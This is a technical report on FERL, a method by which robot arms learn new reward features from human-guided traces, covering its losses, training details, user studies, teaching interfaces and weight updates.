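Suppose the untrained network assigns 0.4 to a state directly above the laptop and 0.9 to a later state 20 cm to the side. The probability P that the first state has the higher value is then 38%, and the pair adds 0.97 to the loss. Training pushes the first value up and the second down with a strength of 1 − P, or 0.62. Once the first value is higher by 1, the pair adds only 0.31 to the loss. At a gap of 5, it adds less than 0.01, and training barely changes either value. Most of the adjustment therefore goes to pairs that are still in the wrong order or nearly tied.

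Bobu and colleagues adapted this loss from preference learning, where a system learns a reward from people's choices between trajectories. In FERL, the network learns a feature instead of a reward, and the comparisons come from traces.

### The equivalence loss

The ordering loss compares states only within a trace, so it doesn't put the values from different traces on a common scale. Suppose the person gives one laptop trace 10 cm above the table and another 60 cm above it. The network could order every pair within each trace correctly by letting the feature fall from 10 to 6 along the low trace and from 4 to 0 along the high one. But the robot would then rate holding the cup directly over the laptop at 60 cm (a value of 4) as better than holding it well clear of the laptop at 10 cm (a value of 6).

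To prevent this, the robot also pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other trace, and does the same with the ends. The two states in such a pair should have equal values, so the probability should be 50% whichever state comes first. The *equivalence loss* penalises departures from that in both directions:

L_equiv = −[sum of log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s) over all equivalence pairs]

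When its two values are equal, a pair adds 1.39 to the loss, which is the minimum. A gap of 1 raises this to 1.63, and a gap of 5 raises it to 5.01. In the example with two heights, the two starts differ by 6, as do the two ends, so each pair adds about 6.

On its own, the equivalence loss would be useless, because a network that gave every state the same value would satisfy it perfectly. The ordering loss rules out that solution, since each tied pair costs 0.69. Training therefore minimises the two together:

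L = L_ord + λ × L_equiv

The constant λ sets how much the equivalence pairs count. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the two values directly, but this gave worse results.

In the 2021 version, Bobu and colleagues wrote both losses as a cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with a target of 1 for ordered pairs and 0.5 for equivalent ones. The 2021 formula differs from the 2022 one only by a factor of ½ on the equivalence term, so for the same λ it gives equivalent pairs half as much influence.

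### Ten traces and 4,740 pairs

Ten traces of 31 states give 10 × 465 = 4,650 ordered pairs. The ten starts form only 45 pairs with one another, and so do the ten ends, which makes 90 equivalence pairs. Bobu and colleagues report that this imbalance can leave training stuck on a solution where the start and end values differ considerably between traces.

They respond by including each equivalence pair five times and setting λ to 10. Each pair then counts 50 times, for a weighted total of 4,500, close to the 4,650 ordered pairs. But the totals balance only for about this many traces of this length. The number of ordered pairs grows in proportion to the number of traces, while the number of equivalence pairs grows roughly with its square. Five traces give 2,325 ordered pairs and a weighted total of 1,000 for equivalence pairs, while 20 traces give 9,300 and 19,000. A single trace gives no equivalence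 pairs.

Repeating each equivalence pair five times puts these pairs in more of the training batches, so the network is trained more regularly to keep the traces lined up. Multiplying λ by five would have the same effect on the total, but it wouldn't change how often the pairs appear. Each training step uses a batch of 32 pairs. If the batches are random draws from all the pairs, repetition reduces the share with no equivalence pair from more than half to about one in 20.

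The 4,650 ordered pairs carry far less information than 4,650 separate judgements would, because the 30 pairs of neighbouring states in a trace determine the order of all 31 states and so imply the other 435 pairs. The extra pairs do reduce the effect of an unsteady hand. If three successive states end up in reverse order, two of the 30 neighbouring pairs are wrong, but only three of all 465 pairs are.

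When a whole trace fits two explanations, such as moving away from the laptop and moving left, all 465 pairs from that trace fit both, so they don't help the network choose between them. Ten traces are then closer to ten observations than to thousands. Some ambiguities remain however many traces the person gives. Ngui and colleagues found that the robot can resolve these only if the person also moves the objects.

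To predict which of two networks would generalise better, Bobu and colleagues trained each network on half of the traces and tested it on the other half. Splitting the pairs at random would have been misleading, since nearly identical pairs from the same trace would have appeared in both halves.

### The network and its training

The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The output unit also computes a weighted sum but applies a softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), which turns any number into a positive one.

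The input has up to 36 numbers, of which 27 are the coordinates of the joints and objects and nine give the orientation of the hand. In principle, the robot's joint angles and the positions of the objects would be enough, because the rest follows from the geometry of the arm, but the network would then have to learn that geometry as well as the feature. Bobu and colleagues found that calculating the positions in advance gave significantly better features from the same amount of data.

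With 36 inputs, the network has about 6,600 adjustable numbers, while ten traces contain 310 states. Many settings of those numbers can therefore fit the traces equally well, and the details of training affect which one the robot learns.

Bobu and colleagues train the network with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each of the network's parameters. The learning rate is 0.001, and a weight decay of 0.001 pulls the parameters towards zero. Training runs for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. With ten traces of 31 states, each epoch takes about 160 steps, for a total of about 16,000. The researchers tried a few training settings but did not tune them extensively.

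In every epoch they also rescale the network's output, using the highest and lowest values it produces over the training data:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

This puts the feature on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights in the reward easier to compare. If closeness to the laptop ran from 0 to 10 and height from 0 to 1, equal weights would make the laptop count ten times as much over the full range. The limits come only from states in the traces, so the network may still give a value above 1 or below 0 to a state outside the traces.

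### How relative values change the comparison

If the person attaches a relative value to the start or end of a trace, the robot adjusts the network's value for that state before comparing it with the others in the equivalence loss. In the 2022 version, with v₀ for the start and vₙ for the end, both written as fractions, the adjusted values are:

start: φ(s₀) + (1 − v₀) × range

end: φ(sₙ) − vₙ × range

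The range is the difference between the network's highest and lowest values. Suppose these are 10 and 0, and the person marks a start as 30%. The robot adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the network's value for that state. If the value is 3, the adjusted value is 10, the same as for an unmarked start at the maximum, so the loss is as low as it can be. If the value is 8, the adjusted value is 15, and training lowers it. For an end marked 30%, the robot instead subtracts 0.3 × 10 = 3, so a value of 3 matches an unmarked end at 0.

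The 2021 formula from Bobu and colleagues leads to the same comparisons as the 2022 formula when the range is 1 and the labels mean the same thing. It subtracts the label from the value at a start, and adds 1 minus the label to the value at an end. Under those conditions, each result differs from its 2022 counterpart by exactly 1, but the robot only compares starts with starts and ends with ends, so the extra 1 cancels. The 2022 formula also works when the range isn't 1.

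The labels change only the equivalence pairs. This creates a conflict for one of the traces that Bobu and colleagues suggest for the feature about two objects. The trace runs along the line between the objects and has the same label at both ends. As they describe the method, the robot would still turn it into ordered pairs that push the value at the start above the value at the end. The labels would pull the two values together, and the result would be a compromise. The other suggested traces, which lead away from the objects or the gap between them, avoid this problem because the feature does decrease along them.

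### What the traces leave open

The two losses do not determine how quickly the feature falls between the ends of a trace, so a formula and its square can fit the same traces. A robot could learn that the danger to the laptop falls steadily over 30 cm, or that it stays at its maximum for 15 cm and then vanishes. In the first case, the robot would benefit from every extra centimetre of distance. In the second, it would treat 2 cm and 14 cm as equally bad and might plan a path 16 cm from the centre of the laptop, as if that were completely safe.

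In its usual applications, the Bradley-Terry model can recover the size of a gap in strength from how often each side wins. If one player beats another in 73% of their games, the gap is about 1. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Ford established in 1957 that the strengths are identifiable, meaning that the model's probabilities determine them once the scale has a fixed zero point. A trace doesn't provide informative win rates, because the earlier state wins every time. The best-fitting gap is then as large as possible for every pair, however similar the two states are. If the person's hand is unsteady, the earlier state sometimes loses, but how often depends on the steadiness of the hand as well as the shape of the feature.

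The losses don't determine the overall scale either. If all the pairs are in the right order, doubling every value makes the ordering loss smaller. If the values at the starts are also exactly equal, and so are the values at the ends, doubling doesn't change the equivalence loss. The scale matters because it affects which shape fits best.

A small calculation, which does not come from the FERL papers, illustrates this. It compares two ways a feature can fall over a trace of four states, either in equal steps (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) or in one sudden drop (1, 1, 0, 0). The table gives the ordering loss for both, first with feature values from 0 to 1 and then with those values multiplied by ten. It repeats the comparison for a trace of 31 states, where the sudden drop has 16 states at the high value followed by 15 at the low value.

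| Shape of the feature | Loss on a scale of 0 to 1 | Loss on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 states, equal steps | 2.76 | 0.11 |
| 4 states, cliff | 2.64 | 1.39 |
| 31 states, equal steps | 250 | 58 |
| 31 states, cliff | 231 | 156 |

On the narrow scale, the cliff has a lower total loss than equal steps. No gap can be larger than 1, so even the best-separated pair has a loss of 0.31. The cliff gives four of the six pairs this maximum gap, while equal steps give it to only one, and this more than makes up for the cliff's two tied pairs. On the wide scale, equal steps have a clearly lower total loss. Neighbours are 3.3 apart, which already makes their loss very small, so a wider gap would reduce it only slightly. The two tied pairs on the cliff still have a loss of 0.69 each.

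For four states on the narrow scale, no other arrangement does better than the cliff. With 31 states, the best shape is slightly gentler, with about 12 states at the maximum, 12 at the minimum, and the whole drop over the seven in between. If the person moves at a steady pace over 30 cm, the feature would hardly change for about the first 12 cm and then fall to nearly zero over the next 7 cm.

Which of these cases applies to FERL depends on whether the losses use the network's values before or after they are rescaled to a range of 1, and the two papers are unclear on this. The 2021 version defines the feature as a number between 0 and 1, which suggests the losses use rescaled values and would favour the cliff. The 2022 version allows any non-negative number and lists normalisation as the last step of the algorithm. Its formula for relative values includes the range, which would be unnecessary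 if the range were always 1. These details suggest the losses use the values before rescaling, but the same paper describes rescaling the output in every epoch.

If the losses use the values before rescaling, the range can grow during training. Weight decay limits this growth by discouraging large weights, and so does capping training at 100 epochs. The equivalence loss also limits it, because a wider range magnifies any remaining differences between the starts. Two starts that differ by a fifth of the range raise the loss 0.01 above its minimum when the range is 1, and 0.87 when it is 10.

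The network also influences the shape of the learned feature. Its output changes continuously as the hand moves, and weight decay favours gradual slopes because a very steep drop between two nearby states needs large weights. States with similar coordinates therefore tend to get similar values, which helps fill in values between traces. Without this effect, a point 15 cm to the left of the laptop and a point 15 cm to the right could have quite different values, even though their traces started and ended alike.

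The person's pace can also affect the learned feature. If the robot records states at regular time intervals, slower movement produces more states per centimetre. When training favours equal steps, it favours equal changes in the feature between consecutive recorded states, however far apart those states are. Suppose the person moves cautiously near the laptop, so that half of the recorded states fall within the first 5 cm of a 30 cm trace. The ordering loss would then favour a feature that loses about half of its value in those 5 cm. Other traces and the smoothness of the network may reduce this effect, but the losses do not correct for speed.

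Bobu and colleagues found that the learned features closely resembled the formulas they were meant to match, which suggests that training didn't usually produce a severe cliff. But their choice of formulas made a close match easier. Five of the six fall linearly as some distance changes, and equal steps produce the same shape when a teacher moves at a steady pace. A feature that fell with the square of the distance would have been a harder test, because equal steps would give the wrong values.

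The person can supply some of the missing information by using relative values. If she starts another trace 15 cm from the laptop and marks that point 50%, the equivalence loss pulls the feature there towards half of its range, which matches a straight-line fall. If she marks it 25%, the loss pulls the feature towards the value from the squared version. A few such traces at different distances could determine the feature's shape fairly closely.

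Comparisons between individual states can also provide this information. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) simulates people's answers to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model and treats two states as equivalent when their values are close enough. Ties can then occur anywhere on the scale, whereas unlabelled traces provide them only at the top and bottom. The simulated people confuse similar states more often than very different ones, so, given enough answers, their mistakes can be used to estimate how large the gaps between states are.

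## How many traces are needed, and can non-experts give them?

An expert needed only about four traces each to teach a real robot arm to measure height above the table and closeness to a laptop. Bobu and colleagues found this by teaching six features to a 7-joint JACO arm and tracking how accuracy changed as they added traces.

### Accuracy against the number of traces

The expert, who knew how the algorithm worked, recorded a pool of 20 or 40 traces for each of the six features. The researchers then trained a network on each of many random subsets of these pools. For each feature, they tried nine trace counts and drew ten subsets per count, which makes 540 networks in total.

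To test a network, they compared its values with the formula in 10,000 states, sampled evenly from everywhere the arm can reach. Many of these states are far from any trace, so a network could not do well just by memorising the traces. The researchers squared the difference between the learned and the true value in each state and averaged the squares. They then divided the result by the average error of untrained networks:

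normalised error = mean squared error of the learned feature / average mean squared error of untrained networks

A value of 1 means that the network is no better than random, and 0 means that it matches the formula perfectly.

With the largest sets of traces, the learned features were far more accurate than random ones (p < 0.0001), and the error fell as the researchers added traces (p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well, while some others needed more. The feature about two objects was the hardest to learn. With ten traces, the network found roughly where the objects were but missed the finer structure around them until the researchers removed the inputs this feature doesn't need.

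A low normalised error is easier to reach for some features than for others, as the following calculation, which is not from the FERL papers, shows. Suppose the zone around the laptop covers a tenth of the area within reach, and the true feature falls linearly from 1 at the laptop to 0 at the edge of the zone. If an untrained network outputs 0.5 everywhere, its mean squared error is about 0.23. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has an error of about 0.017, because it is right in the nine-tenths of the area outside the zone. Its normalised error is about 0.07, even though it has learned nothing about the laptop.

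Maps of the learned values rule out this kind of failure. In Bobu and colleagues' maps of networks trained on ten traces, the laptop feature peaks above the laptop. In their 2026 study of traces made by moving objects, Ngui and colleagues added two measures. One checks whether the network identifies the states where the true feature is at least 0.4, and the other whether it ranks states in the right order.

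Results also varied less from one subset to the next as the subsets grew (p = 0.007). More traces probably make the outcome more reliable, but part of the drop in variation comes from larger subsets sharing more traces. Two random sets of ten from a pool of 20 have five traces in common on average, while two sets of four have fewer than one. The results would probably have varied more if the expert had recorded ten new traces for every run.

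### What the count depends on

No theorem gives the number of traces needed to guarantee a given accuracy. The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that training examples are drawn at random from the same population as the test cases. Here a person chooses the traces and normally starts them where the feature is high, while the test states can be anywhere within reach. The figure of four traces is therefore only a measurement for two simple features, one careful teacher and one kind of network.

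Features that depend on more coordinates tend to need more traces. Height above a fixed table depends on one coordinate of the hand. Closeness to the laptop depends on four, the horizontal coordinates of the hand and the laptop, although the laptop's two don't change if it isn't moved. The feature about two objects depends on six, and the person also has to cover separate regions, one above each object and one between them.

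The directions of the traces matter as well as their number. The expert planned each pool to cover the space, but the researchers drew traces from it at random. If a pool of 20 laptop traces had pointed in four directions, with five in each, a random set of four would have covered all four directions only 13% of the time. A teacher who plans to give only four traces can do better than the experiment suggests by choosing four different directions, but will do worse if all four go to the left.

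The count also depends on the network getting suitable inputs. In the main experiment, it received only positions or only orientations, whichever the feature needed. When it received both, errors were higher for every feature and every number of traces.

The number of traces needed also depends on the type of network. Ngui and colleagues repeated the comparison for the laptop feature with FERL's network and three others, training each five times for every trace count. All four eventually learned the feature from movements of the robot, but one that represented the scene as a graph of objects needed more traces. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none learned from such movements that only the laptop mattered.

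Ten traces per feature has become a common choice. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares FERL with a rival method on a UR10 arm, using ten traces from a simulated person for each missing feature. It evaluates only the robot's final behaviour, so it does not show how accurate the features were. At that rate, a person teaching three features has to give 30 traces before the robot starts learning how much each one should count.

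### Letting the robot choose where a trace starts

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could reduce this effort by choosing the starting points itself. It would train several networks, called an *ensemble*, on the traces it already has, each with different random initial parameters. Near the traces, the networks should give similar values because they all fit the same data. Where their values differ most, the traces provide little information about the feature, so the robot would ask for a new trace starting there.

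Suppose the person has moved the robot's hand to the left and right of the laptop but never towards the front of the table. At a point 20 cm in front of the laptop, one network outputs 0.8 and another outputs 0.1. The robot moves its hand to that point and asks the person to continue from there.

The request conflicts with FERL's convention that every trace starts at the feature's maximum unless the person says otherwise. With a radius of 30 cm, the true value at the requested starting point is a third of the maximum. If the person moved the hand away from there, the robot would learn too high a value for that point unless she labelled the start 33. If the feature was already zero at the point the robot picked, she could not give a falling trace from it. Bobu and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty. The robot could probably avoid it by asking for a trace that passes through the uncertain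 point instead of one that starts there.

An ensemble can also miss gaps in the data. If the laptop stayed in one place during teaching, the networks may differ only in scenes where it is somewhere else. The robot can't create those scenes by moving its own arm, so it would have to ask the person to move the laptop.

No published study appears to have tested this way of choosing traces. Bobu and colleagues took the idea from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which applies it to whole rewards. That paper's method, ReQueST, generates trajectories and has a person label each step. Each round includes a trajectory where the ensemble is most uncertain, one with a high predicted reward, one with a low predicted reward, and one unlike the earlier data. The ensemble is then retrained on all the labels. Because the person only judges movements and never produces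 them, success with ReQueST would not show that people can give good traces from starting points the robot has chosen.

The closest test with individual features is in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021), where a robot learned nine spatial concepts, such as one object being above, near or in front of another. In one condition, a simulated person arranged the objects to give a balanced set of positive and negative examples. In the others, the robot arranged the objects and the person only said whether the concept applied. The robot chose arrangements at random, looked for ones where its current network gave a value close to 0.5, or mixed the two. It could also make small changes to rare examples it had already found.

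Choosing which arrangements to ask about helped most when positive examples were rare. For seven of the nine concepts, random arrangements gave only about 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones. Two randomly placed objects are rarely one above the other, for example, so the answer to random questions was mostly "no". Random questions already worked well for the other two concepts, "near" and "forward". Mixing random and uncertain arrangements gave the most consistent results, and reusing rare examples helped further, especially when the robot had few answers.

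This suggests that traces may gain less than labels do. A person who starts a trace above the laptop gives the robot examples of high values, so it doesn't have to search for them. The robot is more likely to be uncertain mainly about directions and distances that the person has not covered. The experiment does not show how much an ensemble would help with that, because the robot measured its uncertainty with a single network.

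The concept study also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to provide examples. An expert could label 100 arrangements in 2 minutes but needed 10 minutes to create 100. With well-chosen questions, accuracy could reach 80% after 500 labels, or about 10 minutes of work. Bobu and colleagues did not compare these times with the time needed to give traces. One trace puts many states in order, so a fair comparison would have to measure the accuracy gained per minute of the person's time.

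Merker and colleagues have tested active questions with real people, but their questions concern the weights of features that the robot already has.

### Twelve people in a simulator

An expert knows what the network needs, so Bobu and colleagues tested whether non-experts can teach features. They recruited 12 people from a university campus, 11 of them men and all aged 18 to 30. None knew FERL, but all had a technical background. The researchers had planned to use the real arm but ran the study online because of the pandemic. Participants dragged a simulated JACO arm with a mouse and used buttons to record, save or discard each trace.

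Participants received fairly thorough training. They got a video and a manual with examples of traces that teach a feature well or badly, then had a 10-minute practice session on a feature they would not teach later, the distance from a person, with a radius of 30 cm in every direction. The researchers showed them a 3D picture of the feature's values in 10,000 states and explained what it meant. Each participant gave ten practice traces and saw what the robot had learned, and the researchers went over what had and hadn't worked. Everyone could try again, but nobody did.

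Each participant then gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop, and distance from a person, with a larger zone in front of them than at their sides. This time participants got no feedback until they had taught all three.

The researchers compared the results with two other groups of features. One consisted of 12 untrained networks for each feature. For the other, they recorded 20 traces of each feature in the same simulator and drew 12 random sets of ten that gave errors similar to those from the physical arm. The second group therefore roughly matches an expert's performance on the physical arm, which may have been better or worse than an expert's typical performance in the simulator.

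The participants' features were significantly more accurate than random ones (p < 0.0001), and their errors were much closer to the expert level than the random level. The difference between participants and experts was not significant (p = 0.096).

That last result leaves open whether participants taught as well as experts. If the two groups were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual standard of one in 20. But a real gap could easily produce the same result in a study of this size.

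The p-value of 0.096 comes from a Tukey test, which sets a stricter standard because it compares three groups at once. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, with 36 features in each group, it corresponds to about 0.04 for a comparison of participants and experts alone. The 95% interval for the gap, also adjusted for three groups, runs from slightly below zero to about twice the observed gap, so the data are compatible with no difference. Even this interval may be too narrow, because each participant contributed three features and the expert sets shared many traces.

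The researchers do not claim that the groups were practically equal. To show that, they would have had to decide in advance how large a gap is negligible, and then show that the whole interval stayed within that limit. They expected non-experts to do somewhat worse, and the loss of quality mattered later, when rewards built from several participant-taught features did not reliably beat rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations.

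Participants also rated their experience on a seven-point scale, before and after they saw what the robot had learned. They found it easy to think of traces, felt they understood how traces shaped the feature, and believed they had taught successfully. Seeing the results tended to strengthen that belief. The evidence that teaching took little effort was weaker, and several participants said the mouse made it harder. One wrote that "with manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier". Bobu and colleagues caution that study participants may lean towards positive answers.

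The answers also suggest that people can partly judge their own teaching. Before seeing any results, participants who did better than average on all three features were more certain than the rest that the robot had learned the right feature (p = 0.001). They were also more likely to think they had succeeded (p = 0.020) and found teaching easier (p = 0.020). Only the difference in certainty would remain significant after correcting for the number of questions, and with 12 participants, both groups were small. If the pattern holds in larger studies, a robot could ask people how confident they are before adding the feature to its reward.

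### Headsets, hands and joysticks

*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) tested a different way to give traces. Its system, RADER, shows the person a virtual robot through a headset. The person can grab and turn any link of the arm, with a controller or bare hands. She can also drag a sphere at the tip of the arm, and the software calculates joint angles that bring the robot's hand as close to the sphere as possible.

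The researchers used a Meta Quest 3 headset and a UR5e arm to compare traces of the virtual arm with traces of a physical one. For each of the three features from the user study, they collected 20 traces and ran ten trials. In each trial, they trained a network on ten randomly chosen traces, using the same network structure as in the original experiments.

For the table feature, the headset and the physical arm gave comparable errors, and both learned features followed the true pattern of values. For distance from a person, the errors were very similar, and both networks learned a wider zone than the formula specifies. For the laptop, the average error was lower with the headset. Ngui and colleagues attribute this to a translucent column above the virtual laptop that showed people where to start a trace. With the physical arm high above the table, people had trouble telling whether it was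 directly over the laptop.

The advantage therefore seems to come more from the visual guide than from the virtual robot. A laser pointer or a plumb line might help just as much with a real arm. The study reports averages and standard deviations over the ten trials but no significance tests, so small differences between the two interfaces could be due to chance.

RADER provides some independent support for FERL, since another research group taught the same three features on a different arm. That support is limited because the group adapted the original FERL code and gave all the traces themselves. The study also kept the number of traces at ten, so it can't confirm that four are enough.

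Studies of demonstrations suggest that the 12 participants in the simulator would have done better with a real arm. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared three ways for 12 computer science or engineering students to control a robot: guiding the arm by hand, using virtual reality, and using a spacemouse, a desktop controller that moves in three dimensions. Guiding the arm by hand took less practice than the other two methods (p = 0.038). Demonstrations given by hand also produced the best robot behaviour in opening a drawer and flipping a glass. They did worse when the robot had to push hard on a dispenser, but a trace rarely requires any force on an object.

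In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), participants said that guiding the arm by hand was intuitive and let them express every motion. They found a joystick useful for large movements but awkward for precise orientation. Hand gestures felt more natural for some final adjustments, but tracking failures and unintended vertical movements made the demonstrations longer and more frustrating. An unintended vertical movement would put states in the wrong order in a table trace, but would do little harm in a laptop trace because height doesn't affect that feature.

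The same study found that successful demonstrators seemed to plan the whole task before moving the robot, and that people's later attempts were usually more direct and reliable. People may well give better traces with planning and practice too. If so, the ten practice traces in FERL's user study could have contributed a good deal to the results, and someone who teaches a feature at home without that practice might do worse.

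### Teachers and features that remain untested

Nobody appears to have tested FERL with people without technical training, or with non-experts guiding a real arm. In 2026, Ngui and colleagues gave all the traces themselves and still listed a user study as future work. In the *SIRL* (2023) study, novices taught a robot about the table and the laptop by answering questions about similarity instead of giving traces.

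The participants in the FERL study also taught only three of the six features. They did not have to turn a cup upside down, move the laptop between traces, or mark a trace as starting at half the feature's range. They did not teach the feature about two objects, which gave the expert the most trouble.

In all of these experiments, the teacher knew in advance which feature to convey. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only features they had described to people. But a person who has just pushed a robot away from her laptop may have acted before putting her reason into words. Before she can give traces, she has to decide whether she was protecting the laptop, the papers beside it or her own sleeve.

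In the demonstration study by Merker and colleagues, participants' new demonstrations improved the reward only when the robot named the neglected feature. This is weak evidence that people teach less well when nobody names the feature, because the robot also processed the demonstrations differently in that condition.

Testing features that people hold implicitly would also require a different measure of success, because normalised error compares the network with a formula and these features have none. In the RADER experiment, the network learned a wider zone around the person than the formula specified, which was counted as an error. Ngui and colleagues suggest that the teacher preferred the robot to stay farther away. At home, the person could judge the feature only by watching how the robot behaves with it in new situations.

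## How is the learned feature added to the reward?

When training ends, the robot has a function for closeness to the laptop, but it still needs a weight for how much the person cares about that closeness. It learns the weight from what the person does in the task itself. The online version of FERL, which Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the push that revealed the missing feature. The offline version, which they added in 2022, learns all the weights from a few demonstrations.

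### From the push to a new plan

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, so the feature has no effect on the reward and the robot's plan stays the same at first. The human moved the arm while giving traces, so the robot puts it back where it was just before they began. Then it returns to the push it recorded earlier.

As with any other push, the robot estimates the whole trajectory that the person seems to want. The formula goes back to the work of Bajcsy and colleagues:

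τ(corrected) = τ(original) + μ × A⁻¹ × a

Here a lists the push at every time step, and is zero except at the moment the push happened. The number μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A sets how it spreads along the path. A links each point to its neighbours and holds the two ends in place. If it treated every point separately, only the point under the person's hand would move, leaving a spike in the path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* uses a matrix that penalises changes in velocity. With this matrix, a push that moves the third point of a five-point path by 10 cm also moves the second and fourth by 5 cm each. FERL penalises changes in acceleration, which gives a smoother bend.

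The robot now applies the usual weight update, where Φ is a feature's total along the trajectory:

θ′ = θ − α × [Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)]

Finally, it plans the best path under the new weights and carries on with the task.

The rule follows from the assumption that the person prefers the corrected trajectory. The derivation in *Physical Interaction as Communication* looks for the weights that maximise

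R(corrected) − R(original) − ‖θ − old θ‖² / (2α)

The first two terms favour weights that widen the difference in reward between the trajectories. On their own they would have no maximum, because larger weights can always increase that difference. The last term penalises moving away from the old weights, and the update rule gives the weights that best balance the two aims. The step size α therefore determines how far a push moves the weights from their old values.

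In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues write the reward as θ × Φ but subtract in the update. Together, these formulas would teach the robot the opposite of what the person wants. If the robot maximises a reward, the update needs a plus sign, as in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. Subtracting is correct for a cost, and Bobu and colleagues derived the update that way in 2020. Their FERL experiments also fit a cost, because all the rewards are negative even though the true weights are positive and the features are never negative. This report has used R = −θ × Φ from the start, which makes the formula and the update agree.

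### A worked example

Suppose the robot's weight on distance from the table is 10, its new weight on closeness to the laptop is 0, and α = 1. The push moves the cup away from the laptop and lifts it slightly.

| | Table | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the original trajectory | 2 | 4 |
| Total on the corrected trajectory | 2.5 | 1 |
| Change | +0.5 | −3 |
| Old weight | 10 | 0 |
| New weight if both are updated | 9.5 | 3 |
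| New weight if only the most changed is updated | 10 | 3 |

Before the update, the original trajectory has a cost of 10 × 2 = 20 and the corrected one has a cost of 10 × 2.5 = 25, so the robot's reward rates the corrected trajectory as worse. After the update, with weights of 10 and 3, the costs are 32 and 28, so the corrected trajectory is rated better. The planner can also search other trajectories, and may well find one better than both that goes around the laptop without rising.

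A weight of 3 may still be too low. If the person cares about the laptop as much as the height, its weight should be 10, and at 3 the robot will sometimes pass too close to the laptop in order to stay low. She then has to push again, which raises the weight further. A harder push bends the trajectory more, so it usually changes the weight more. In Bobu and colleagues' 2020 set-up, the robot replans while the person is still pushing, so she can feel the arm change course and let go. The weights don't change without further pushes.

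### Why only one weight changes

The two rows of new weights reflect different interpretations of the lift. If both weights change, the robot treats the lift as deliberate and gives slightly less weight to height. A single slip lowers the table weight by only 0.5, but five such pushes would bring it down to 7.5.

FERL changes only the weight of the feature whose total changed most, a rule that Bajcsy and colleagues tested in 2018. According to their abstract, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people taught better with this rule than when every push updated all the features, and the advantage was greatest in tasks where several features needed changing. The rule can work for these tasks because it applies to each moment rather than to the whole task. A person can correct the height first and the distance from the laptop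 a second later.

Picking the feature with the largest change is a shortcut. In principle, the robot should predict how its best path would change if it gave the laptop feature more weight, do the same for every other feature, and choose the feature whose predicted change is most like the push. Those predictions take too long to compute while someone is holding the arm, so *Physical Interaction as Communication* assumes that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that feature's own total.

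The assumption fails when changing one feature also changes another. Suppose the only way around the laptop leads past the person's face. A push away from the laptop might lower the laptop total by 1 and raise the total for closeness to the person by 2. The rule would then lower the weight on closeness to the person, and the robot would learn that she doesn't mind having the arm near her. The rule also loses information when a push has two purposes. If she pushes the cup down and away because she wants both, the robot learns only one, and she has to push again for the other.

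A lesson about a new feature should make this choice easier, because the person has just shown what she meant. Bobu and colleagues state that the most changed feature after a lesson is the new one. This is likely because the robot only asks for a lesson when the old features don't explain the push well. But the confidence test measures wasted effort, while the update depends on feature totals, so an old feature can still change the most. Suppose the push lowers the laptop total from 4 to 3 and raises the table total from 2 to 4. The rule, applied literally, would cut the table weight from 10 to 8 and leave the laptop weight at 0. The robot would then ignore the feature for which the person had just given ten traces. Always updating the new feature after a lesson would avoid this.

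The person could also say what she meant. QuickLAP, a 2026 method by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines pushes with free-form speech. A language model works out from her words which features matter and how her preference has shifted, and the robot uses this to interpret the push. "Stay away from the laptop" would tell the robot to ignore the lift. "Lower, and away from the laptop" would let it learn two things from one push.

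### Building a reward from scratch

The online version assumes that the robot already has a working reward that is missing a feature, whereas the offline version starts with no features. Bobu and colleagues intend the offline version for a designer preparing a robot for sale, or an owner who resets the robot and sets it up for her own home. The person teaches the features one at a time with traces and then demonstrates the task. The experiments used up to ten traces per feature and as many demonstrations as there were features, from one to three.

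The robot fits the weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method uses the noisily rational model of choice with β fixed at 1 and looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. A demonstration becomes more probable when its own reward rises or when the rewards of the alternatives fall. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, reflects both:

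gradient = average Φ over the robot's own trajectories − average Φ over the demonstrations

If the robot's trajectories have a higher laptop total than the person's, the robot is passing too close to the laptop, and the laptop weight goes up. If the robot's trajectories have a lower table total, the robot is keeping the cup lower than the person does, perhaps at the expense of something else, and the table weight goes down. The gradient is zero when the robot's trajectories have the same average feature totals as the person's, even if the movements themselves differ.

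The robot starts with random weights and updates them 50 times. For each update, it plans the best path between the start and goal of every demonstration, compares the totals for its paths with those for the demonstrations, and adds the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate of 1.0, to the weights. Suppose the only demonstration has totals of 3 for the table and 1 for the laptop, and the robot's current best path has totals of 2 and 4. The table weight falls by 1 and the laptop weight rises by 3. When the robot plans again with the new weights, its totals should be closer to the demonstration's.

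This is the online update with a demonstration in place of the corrected trajectory, except that the robot repeats the step many times, replanning each time, and changes all the weights at once. A demonstration covers the whole task, so there is no reason to credit it to a single feature.

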